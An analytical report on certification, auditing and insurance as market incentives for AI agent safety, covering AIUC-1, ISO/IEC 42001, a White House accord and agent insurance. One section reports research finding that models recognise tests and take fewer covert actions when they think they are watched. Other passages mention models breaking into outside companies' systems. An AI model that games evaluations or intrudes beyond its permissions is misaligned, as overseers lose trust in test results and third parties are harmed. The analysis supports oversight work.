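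AIUC developed the standard with outside groups, including Stanford's trustworthy AI lab and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It updates the standard every quarter, and more than 250 security leaders from large companies support it, according to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor. Security leaders often decide which software their company may buy, so they have reason to want a strict standard.

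Certification has five main steps:

1. The seller decides which agents to put forward. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard.
2. AIUC compares the seller's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then works with the seller to fix what is missing.
3. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence, including the agent's code, configuration and logs, and writes a report.
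4. AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to make it misbehave.
5. AIUC issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

The process usually takes one to two months. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents the test prompts as protection against lax auditing, because an agent either passes thousands of them or it doesn't. This is an advantage over auditing documents alone. But the value of a pass depends on which prompts AIUC chooses and how many failures it tolerates, and no published figure shows how often risky agents pass.

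A perfect test score doesn't rule out successful attacks or accidents. By the earlier calculation, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 0.1% of the time. If its true failure rate is just under that, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Adversarial prompts may also reveal little about unprovoked accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files during a routine job.

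### Who checks the seller, and who checks AIUC

The seller chooses and pays its auditor, as with credit ratings. In February 2026 there was only one accredited auditor, according to a consultancy's listing on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace. The choice has since widened. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, advertises the certificate to its clients in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. More auditors should shorten the queue, but they will also compete for repeat business, and that kind of competition made car emissions testing stations more lenient.

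AIUC-1 partly protects against sellers choosing lenient auditors, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. A seller with a lenient auditor gets an easier document review but faces the same test prompts. The auditor also can't help a seller prepare for the audit, according to the AWS listing.

AIUC, however, does help sellers prepare, then tests their agents and issues their certificates. Suppose an agent has 100 weaknesses, and a first round of tests finds 30, which the seller fixes. If AIUC repeats the same prompts, the agent passes with 70 weaknesses left. A new set of prompts, equally good at finding weaknesses, would expose about 21 of those 70. Whether AIUC's help makes agents safer or only better at passing therefore depends on how many prompts in the final test are new.

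In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser is most concerned that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that issued inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their company would lose money on insurance claims if it certified dangerous agents.

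Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The seller decides what counts as one, which of its agents to certify, and which tools and data the audit covers. A company could certify its most cautious agent and display the badge on a website where it sells five others. This resembles choosing the best of 27 private versions on a leaderboard, except that the seller can probably guess beforehand which agent will do best.

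The controls that protect people other than the customer may be the weakest. Those under "society" are meant to stop people from using an agent for cyberattacks or to cause a catastrophe, and CompliancePoint quotes them as requiring the seller to "implement or document" safeguards. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements under "safety" and "society", and advises customers to ask what testing was done to support them. Customers worried about their own data have good reason to ask, but they have much less reason to ask about attacks on other people's systems, so market pressure is least likely to strengthen the controls against those attacks.

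### Lovable, BlackLine and the accountants

In August 2026 Lovable, whose agent writes software from users' descriptions, became the first coding platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. It was also one of the customers that had left Delve. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that the certificate covers 51 requirements, including human oversight and running code in an isolated environment. It also requires quarterly "third-party red-teaming", in which outsiders attack the agent to find its weaknesses. According to Zeltser, AIUC runs these retests, so they are independent of Lovable but not of the certificate's issuer.

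About 80% of the people who build software with Lovable have no technical background, so few of them are likely to know what the certificate means. Stan says its real audience is corporate purchasing departments, which must approve the product before employees can use it. The certificate is therefore more like the bidding condition discussed earlier than a badge that shoppers pay extra for. Lovable could profit greatly from it without raising its price.

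In November BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in a narrow category is good advertising while certificates are rare. On eBay, sellers gained more from badges in categories where few sellers had one, so later applicants may gain less from the certificate than Lovable and BlackLine.

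The AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC in October. Their joint product combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The two parts complement each other, since one covers how the company protects data and the other covers what the agent does. The partnership also partly answers Zeltser's objection that AIUC-1 has only AIUC's own authority behind it, because accounting firms that do SOC 2 work must follow professional standards and can be disciplined for breaking them.

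But the combination also brings in the weaknesses of SOC 2 that the Delve affair exposed, including peer reviewers who mostly read the auditor's records. It doesn't change how customers use such reports either, so a purchasing department that never opened its supplier's SOC 2 report may not read the second report.

### Certifying a company's procedures

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, auditors certify a company's management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to identify and deal with risks. They check whether someone is responsible for assessing a new agent's risks, whether that person did so, and whether the company corrected the problems it found. They don't measure how often the agent causes accidents.

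Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and sell agents with very different accident rates. In the four-seller market, D could qualify with its 7% rate if it had documented the risk, decided it was acceptable and followed its own procedures. Anthropic announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models still broke into outside companies' systems. One case can't show that the standard is useless, because nobody knows what would have happened with worse procedures, but customers would have been wrong to read the certificate as a promise about the models' behaviour.

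ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger supervision of certifiers than AIUC-1. Independent accreditation bodies assess the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. Fini, a company that sells customer-service agents, notes in its comparison of the schemes that companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 also face regular surveillance audits after certification. However, companies choose and pay their certifiers, and the firm that issued the certificate usually carries out the surveillance audits.

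Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates. A good management system gives some assurance about versions of the agent that nobody has tested yet, and a technical test shows whether the management system is producing safe agents. A customer that can check only one should probably choose the test results if a single accident could be very damaging, because documenting a decision to accept a risk doesn't reduce the risk.

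### Auditing the developers

Most agents run on models from a few large developers, so a flaw in one model can affect many certified products at once. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of these developers but doesn't sell audits itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors get secure access to unpublished information and examine companies' security, safety decisions and internal use of models as well as their products.

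The proposal has four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited examination by an auditor to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Printing the level on the result would help buyers tell how strict a label is. Deep access could also reveal dangers that outside testers miss. In the Claude incidents, for instance, the evidence was in the company's own records. But an auditor with no legal right to that access depends on the company's cooperation, and so has more to lose from an unwelcome report.

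There also have to be enough auditors. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 firms in the UK that assess the trustworthiness of AI systems. Together they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the government thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if it removes barriers to the use of AI. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

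The roadmap attributes the market's weaknesses to the uncertain quality of assessments, a shortage of skilled people, assessors' limited access to information about the systems they assess, and too little work on new methods. It recommends first building a profession, with a code of ethics and agreed skills, and says it is too early to accredit whole firms while technical standards are unsettled. This is sensible if nobody can yet say what a competent audit contains, but in the meantime buyers have little information for comparing auditors.

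The average contribution is only about £1.9 million per firm, and small certifiers have less to lose from a scandal than large ones, so they may have less incentive to be honest. But a firm that believes its market will grow nearly twentyfold has substantial future income to protect, even if its present income is small.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is to have four layers of oversight. The first is a set of controls on its most advanced models, including ones to stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team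 checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

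| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards an auditor could judge them against. Those standards are internal, so each company may be able to decide what counts as passing. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board committees may hold their first meetings before they have any findings to discuss.

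Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a friendly evaluator to examine a narrow question, then present the favourable answer as a verdict on its safety. Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the objection is sound. Gujarat had strict rules on auditors' qualifications, and even these didn't keep auditors honest while factories chose and paid them.

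Desai also argues that if an assessor helped design the controls it is judging, its objectivity deserves scrutiny. By that standard, so does AIUC's, because it works with sellers before testing their agents.

The accord will do little as a market signal unless the companies publish more than it requires. If all six signatories hire an auditor, having one can't help a customer choose between them. Only the findings could help customers tell the companies apart, and under the accord those go to the board. Audits may still make the models safer, because directors who read about a serious danger may find it hard to ignore. But that improvement would come from corporate governance, and a careful developer couldn't use it to charge more than a careless one.

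*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments on AI, based on what they had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. A company with a low score may have done work it didn't disclose, but customers can't tell whether it did. The study recommends making future commitments more specific and more transparent to the public.

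### When a government review becomes a label

Governments can test a developer's models without depending on it for income, so they are natural candidates to do backchecks. They also have powers that private certifiers lack. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government imposed export controls that effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return.

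Customers can't see what such a review covers, because the administration decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating models. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large companies if open models, which anyone can download and run, had no clear way into the process. An official review can therefore serve as a label, though nobody intended it to. Customers don't know how strict the review is, and a developer may lack one only because it couldn't apply.

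The government's testers may not be fully independent either. They work for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about political influence. A government that wants a company to succeed or fail can still pressure testers who don't need the developer's money.

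The administration's AI task force has also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports could help customers far more than another certification badge, but only if the government publishes them.

### Proposals that rely on buyers and investors

In *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), Philip Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin argue for much wider use of market rewards, though they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. They identify four ways money could favour safer developers: insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks before they commit funds. They also recommend standardised disclosure so that insurers, auditors, buyers and investors can compare companies.

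Standardized disclosure would make it harder for a seller to publish only its best result, and would let one competent analyst assess the results for thousands of investors. But investors count harm to strangers only as far as it costs the company money. Without liability, disclosure would work mainly by embarrassing the company. Combining the two could make investors count more of that harm, because the company might have to pay for it.

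*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice. The government would license the regulators, set the results they must achieve and withdraw the licence of any that fail. The regulators would then compete to find cheaper ways of making AI safe.

Companies would choose their own regulators, so the danger is the same as with emissions stations. The plan depends on the government detecting leniency before an accident reveals it, so it needs something like backchecks. The results are also harder to measure because the most important one is the absence of rare disasters.

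Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that has tested products for decades, avoids this conflict because sellers don't pay for its ratings. It buys the products it tests, refuses advertising and relies largely on its members' fees. It is now working with Stanford researchers on "loyal agents", which act in the interest of the person using them. A loyal shopping agent, for instance, wouldn't favour a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission.

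A tester paid by buyers has no reason to flatter sellers and can publish bad results as readily as good ones. But it has trouble raising money, because people who don't pay can learn the results from those who do. The buyers who pay will probably also want to know first how well agents serve them, and only then how agents treat everyone else. An agent can be loyal to its owner and still be unsafe, for example by breaking into a competitor's website to find its owner a better price.

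### When the agent changes after the test

An AI agent can change after it has been tested, a problem known as drift. A restaurant that hires a new chef also keeps its old hygiene grade until the next inspection, but the problem is more extreme for AI agents because the seller can replace the underlying model overnight. A seller that rents its model may not control when this happens. New tools, instructions or data can also change an agent's behaviour. If an update made an agent worse by as much as Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5, an old test result would be misleading.

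How long a result stays relevant depends on how often the seller updates the agent and how often the certifier tests it. If updates arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the gap between tests is T years, the share of time when customers are using the version that the certifier tested is:

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Average number of updates a year | Tested every quarter | Tested once a year |
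|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 43% |
| 4 | 63% | 25% |
| 12 | 32% | 8% |

AIUC's quarterly tests are therefore a large improvement on an annual audit. But if an agent changes every month, customers are using the tested version less than a third of the time. Zeltser also notes that the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit, so customers should ask for the latest quarterly results and check which model versions they cover.

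Under a stricter rule, the certificate would lapse whenever the seller changed the model and be restored after a new test. At the earlier price of $3,000 for 300 test tasks, testing twelve updates a year would cost $36,000. A safe seller that keeps $15 per contract would need 2,400 contracts a year to cover this, which is easy for a large company but may be impossible for a new one. As a cheaper compromise, the seller could run an agreed set of tests before each update, and the certifier could repeat a random sample of them without telling the seller in advance which updates it would check.

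### Agents that behave better during tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI agent might do something similar even if nobody planned it, because a model can learn to tell tests from real work.

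*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well have overtaken people.

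Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that it does. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when their reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested than when it didn't. The researchers manipulated this reasoning to check that awareness was a cause.

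Even a small amount of such behaviour could ruin a good certificate. Suppose some risky agents recognise the strict test from the earlier example and behave safely until it ends, so they pass 90% of the time, as safe agents do.

| Risky agents that recognise the test | Risky agents that pass | Reward for being safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $19.20 |
| One in eight | 20% | $14.85 |
| Half | 50% | $5.71 |

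Being safe costs $15, so it is no longer profitable once about one in eight risky agents can recognise the test. This calculation also assumes that buyers know how often risky agents pass. Buyers and the certifier may not find out, because risky agents that recognise the test look exactly like safe ones.

The 2026 incidents revealed a related danger, because Claude attacked real systems while treating them as simulated. An agent that is careful when it believes the consequences are real can still cause harm in ordinary use if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation and acts recklessly. More realistic tests help with agents that behave well only when watched, but they don't teach an agent to be careful when it is unsure whether a situation is real.

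Records of real work are harder to fake than test results, so the auditor's review of production logs under AIUC-1 is valuable as long as the auditor chooses which logs to read. Certifiers could also place test tasks among an agent's normal jobs, with the customer's permission, and compare the results with the official test's. A large gap would be a reason to withdraw the certificate even if the agent had passed the official test.

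### The schemes side by side

The last row of the table gives the reformed factory audits in Gujarat for comparison.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | Are failures public? | Independent backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Seller | Seller, but AIUC runs the technical tests | No known list | None known, since AIUC does its own quarterly retests |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Seller | Seller | No known list | Peer review of the SOC 2 auditor's work |
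| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company | Company, from accredited certifiers | Not usually | Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers but don't test agents |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Not required, since reports go to the board | None specified |
| US government reviews | Taxpayers | Government | No, and the criteria are secret | None known |
| Consumer Reports | Mainly members and donors | It does its own tests | Yes, it publishes poor ratings | None built in, but anyone can buy the product and test it |
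| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Central fund | Researchers, at random | No, results went to the regulator | Yes, for 20% of measurements |

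## Insurance and warranties as proof of safety

A seller can promise to compensate the buyer if its agent causes an incident. In the earlier worked example, a warranty that repays the buyer's full $1,000 loss costs the safe seller, with its 1% incident rate, an average of $10 per contract, and the risky seller, with its 4% rate, $40. Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper, one of the two behind the unravelling argument, also showed how warranties can reveal quality this way.

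A buyer with a full warranty loses nothing from an incident, so it would pay $40 more for an agent with one than for a risky agent without one. The safe seller spends $15 of this on safety and $10 on payouts, and keeps the other $15. A risky seller offering the same warranty would spend the whole $40 on payouts and gain nothing. The buyer doesn't have to understand a certificate or trust a certifier.

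A warranty also gives sellers a reason to become safer, because safer agents lead to fewer payouts.

| Warranty pays per incident | Average cost to a safe seller | Average cost to a risky seller | Saving from being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $2.50 | $10 | $7.50 |
| $500 | $5.00 | $20 | $15.00 |
| $750 | $7.50 | $30 | $22.50 |
| $1,000 | $10.00 | $40 | $30.00 |

Safety costs $15, so it pays for itself once the warranty is above $500. But a partial warranty doesn't prove that the seller's agent is safe. If buyers took a $750 warranty as proof, they would pay $37.50 for it, and a seller with only a risky agent to offer could profit because the warranty payouts would average $30.

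The buyer must also notice the incident and show that the agent caused it. If buyers successfully claim for only 40% of incidents, being safe saves a seller $12 under the full warranty, which is less than safety costs. Warranties should therefore work better for deleted databases than for silent data leaks. Even when the damage is obvious, the developer may argue that the buyer set up the agent badly or gave it too much access, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The developer may sometimes be right, because a buyer with a full warranty has less reason to be careful.

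### What developers promise now

Large model developers' contracts typically contain no warranty of performance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's are comparable, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The main exception to these limited protections is intellectual property, where several developers cover customers against claims.

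Suppose a customer pays $900 a year for an agent and an accident costs $10,000. Under a 12-month cap, the customer bears at least $9,100 of the loss. Cutting the yearly chance of an accident from 7% to 1% prevents an average of $600 a year in losses but saves the seller at most $54 in payments. In the four-seller market, that improvement cost $500.

Some smaller developers guarantee their agents with their own money. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, approves of this but warns that they may not have enough to honor the guarantees. He said this on The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC. A start-up that would go bankrupt after one large claim can offer a generous warranty cheaply, whether or not its agent is safe.

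### What an insurer has at stake

An insurer can make the promise believable by paying the claims in return for a premium. Unlike a certifier, it loses money directly if it mistakes a risky agent for a safe one. Suppose it charges $12 per contract to cover an agent it believes is safe. If the agent is actually risky and claims average $40 per contract, the insurer loses $28,000 on a seller with 1,000 contracts. In the earlier example, a risky seller of that size would pay a certifier up to $24,000 for an undeserved label, and the certifier would profit unless somebody found out. An insurer that took the same bribe would still lose at least $4,000, even if nobody found out.

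The insurer still has to tell safe agents from risky ones. If half of sellers are safe and the insurer uses the strict test from the earlier example, claims average $13 for agents that pass and $37 for those that fail. If premiums match these costs, the $24 gap between them equals the price premium for the label, and the reward for being safe is again $19.20, or only $8.24 with the weak test. At first, insurance rewards safety no better than a label based on the same test, but the insurer has a reason to improve the test and gradually learns from claims which results predicted accidents.

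A deductible, the part of each loss that the seller must pay itself, can make up for a weak test. With a weak test and a $500 deductible, being safe saves the seller $15 in deductible payments and $4.12 in premiums. The total of $19.12 is more than the cost of safety.

If the insurer can't tell safe agents from risky ones, it has to charge everyone about $25. Safe sellers, whose claims average $10, may then skip insurance, which leaves the insurer with the risky ones. This is the lemons problem again, with the insurer as the uninformed buyer. According to CSIS, the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers lack information about how their clients use it.

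AIUC has less at stake than an insurer. Its founders said they planned to run it as a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies while other companies pay the claims. AIUC's pay would depend on the policies' profits, so it could lose its commission but wouldn't pay for the damage. The founders said certification costs a seller roughly five to six figures a year. If AIUC earned $50,000 from certifying a seller and expected a $10,000 insurance commission, passing a dangerous agent would put the $10,000 at risk, while rejecting it could cost AIUC $60,000.

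Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. He acknowledges that Moody's also risked its reputation when it rated bonds, but Moody's had no money directly at stake. The threat should be stronger for AIUC, because the insurers that pay the claims will notice bad certificates sooner than the public would.

### Cover on sale in 2026

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its announcement of the policy gives no limit, price or exclusions. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per client. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents, so if they all failed together, the full $50 million would come to about $17 per agent.

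The terms of Lovable's cover are also unclear. Stan reports that the certificate comes with insurance through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, and that this insurance protects customers who use the agent. But AIUC's founders had earlier described insurance as a separate yearly purchase. A customer should ask for the policy and check whom it pays, for what and up to what amount.

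Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, launched in October with $10 million from investors. It measures the risk of each agent a company runs, blocks decisions that break the company's rules and insures the remaining risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It repeats the measurement whenever an agent's model, tools or data change, which would help with drift. But $10 million wouldn't pay for many large claims, and the launch report doesn't name an insurer backing the coverage.

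| Provider | What it covers | Known limit | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Losses caused by certified agents | Up to $50 million per client | AIUC-1 certificate |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations, including by autonomous agents | Up to $25 million per organisation | None known |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance below a level agreed in advance | None known | Insurer and client agree on a measure of accuracy or errors |
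| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | None known | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | None known | Excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT |
| Harbor | Losses from agents it has measured | None known | None known |

No provider in the table is known to publish its prices. A discount for safer agents would reward their sellers, and AIUC promised at its launch that prices would reflect how safe an agent is, according to Fortune (2025). But customers can't check the size of any discount.

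Munich Re's product is the closest to the warranty in the worked example, since it pays when a measurement falls short. Armilla AI (2026) announced its $25 million limit in January, after getting more backing from insurers at Lloyd's. Existing insurers are also adding explicit AI cover to ordinary policies. CFC added it to seven product lines in June and then, following Beazley, to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

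The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that explicitly covers generative AI. They may not do so in practice, and the extra money would buy compensation without necessarily making the agent safer.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Other insurers are removing AI coverage from their ordinary policies. A standard form that took effect in January 2026 lets American insurers exclude injuries, property damage and some advertising claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. However, an insurer may never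 add an approved exclusion to a customer's policy. AIG filed for one but said it had no current plans to use it.

Insurance policies may start to exclude AI agents, as the company that writes the standard forms confirmed in July that it was drafting such exclusions. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers are also reviewing their definitions after the summer's incidents, including whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. Small differences in wording could decide a claim. For example, a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

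Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in such policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. AIUC has an interest in the conclusion, but the AI exclusions in other policies suggest that many insurers share the concern.

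Silent cover weakens the reward for safety because careful and careless companies pay the same for their AI risk. An exclusion makes each company bear its own AI losses, which gives it more reason to choose a safe agent. But it can leave victims unpaid if the company can't afford to compensate them.

### Pricing accidents that have rarely happened

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. The known losses vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statements, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers could learn little about the likely cost of an agent's next accident by averaging such cases, and even a good claims record can become outdated when the seller replaces the agent's model.

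AIUC's founders propose using adversarial tests to fill the gap. The tests measure how often an agent fails under a given attack, and insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs. According to Kvist, some agents initially fail in up to 25% of certain attacks, and fixing the problems can often cut that rate by 90%.

These results are useful for comparing agents, but they don't show how many attacks an agent will face. Suppose 2.5% of attacks on an agent succeed, and each successful attack costs $1,000. Expected losses are $25 a year if the agent faces one attack a year and $2,500 if it faces a hundred. The results also don't show how often accidents happen without an attack.

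### Thousands of claims at once

Insurance works best when clients' accidents are independent of each other. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects $10 million in claims a year, and claims would exceed $20 million in at most about one year in 500.

Now suppose all the clients run the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that harms all of them at once. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford this kind of loss, where one developer's mistake leads to 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

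The same problem can make it profitable for an insurer to charge too little. An insurer with $20 million can lose no more than that in the bad year, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. It could charge each client $1,000 and make a profit in 99 years out of 100. An insurer that planned to pay every claim would need to charge $10,000, and it would lose its customers long before anyone discovered that the cheap policies couldn't cover their claims. Regulators require insurers to hold reserves to prevent this, but nobody knows how large the reserves should be for a flaw in a widely used model.

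### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent. Insurers had a clear interest in making their clients more secure, and the market grew to nearly $15 billion in 2025. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, and they set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, they may also have helped finance the criminals who attacked their clients.

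CSIS says this is because insurers can't see inside clients' systems, incident data isn't shared, and there are no standards an auditor could check. In the same report, it credits insurers' requirements with shaping companies' cybersecurity practices. Both could be true if companies adopted the measures on an insurer's questionnaire without becoming much harder to hack. The summary doesn't compare break-ins at insured and uninsured companies, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because companies that expect attacks have more reason to buy insurance.

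Insurance has a better record with fires and cars. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, set building rules and inspected houses. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. But house fires and car crashes are easy to notice, and insurers could learn from thousands of similar ones.

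To an insurer, AI agents are more like computer networks than houses, because they change often and their failures can stay hidden. But agents are easier to test than networks, since an insurer can run the same agent through thousands of tasks. This gives insurers a better chance of judging the risk than they had with cyber insurance, provided they don't compete for customers by accepting easier tests.

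### Making sellers pay for harm to strangers

A warranty to the buyer doesn't cover harm to anyone else. In the earlier example of third-party harm, being safe costs $35 per contract but would reduce payouts under a full warranty by only $30.

If legal liability makes the seller pay for outsiders' losses as well as the buyer's, being safe saves it the full $90 per contract. An insurer that covers this liability would also have to count harm to outsiders when it sets its premium. Even if only one outsider in ten gets compensation, being safe in this example saves the seller $36, just enough to cover the cost of safety.

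However, outsiders may find it hard to get compensation, because they have no contract with the seller and may not notice the harm or know whose agent caused it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for security. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS reported on the case. British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured person must prove negligence, although there is no settled standard of care for AI developers. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 but extended its product liability rules to software.

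*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, meaning the responsible company pays even if it wasn't negligent. Victims then wouldn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done. The law could instead make the buyer pay, which Hay and Spier found more efficient if buyers can afford it. But today's contracts put much of the risk on small businesses that can't afford to pay.

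### When the harm exceeds what anyone can pay

Liability stops working as an incentive when the damage is greater than the seller's assets and insurance. Economists call such a seller judgment-proof, because a court can't collect money the seller doesn't have. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Removing this risk is worth $1 million a year to society. If the seller has $100 million and insurance for another $50 million, the seller and insurer together expect to save only $15,000 a year by removing it. They would reject a safety measure that cost $100,000 a year, even though it is worth ten times as much to society.

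Compulsory insurance can raise the amount at stake. If the law required $1 billion of cover, removing the risk would save the seller and its insurer about $110,000 a year, and the measure would be worth buying. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to be required to carry it, as nuclear power companies are.

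A requirement this large would currently be hard to meet. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and the largest known limit for agent insurance is $50 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates on standards, incident data and pricing.

American nuclear operators must buy insurance, and the law makes them responsible even for a supplier's mistake. In return, the law caps liability, at about $15 billion by Kvist's account, and the government bears the rest. Copying this for AI would be difficult because a single AI model can run inside thousands of companies' products, whereas the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors under one regulator.

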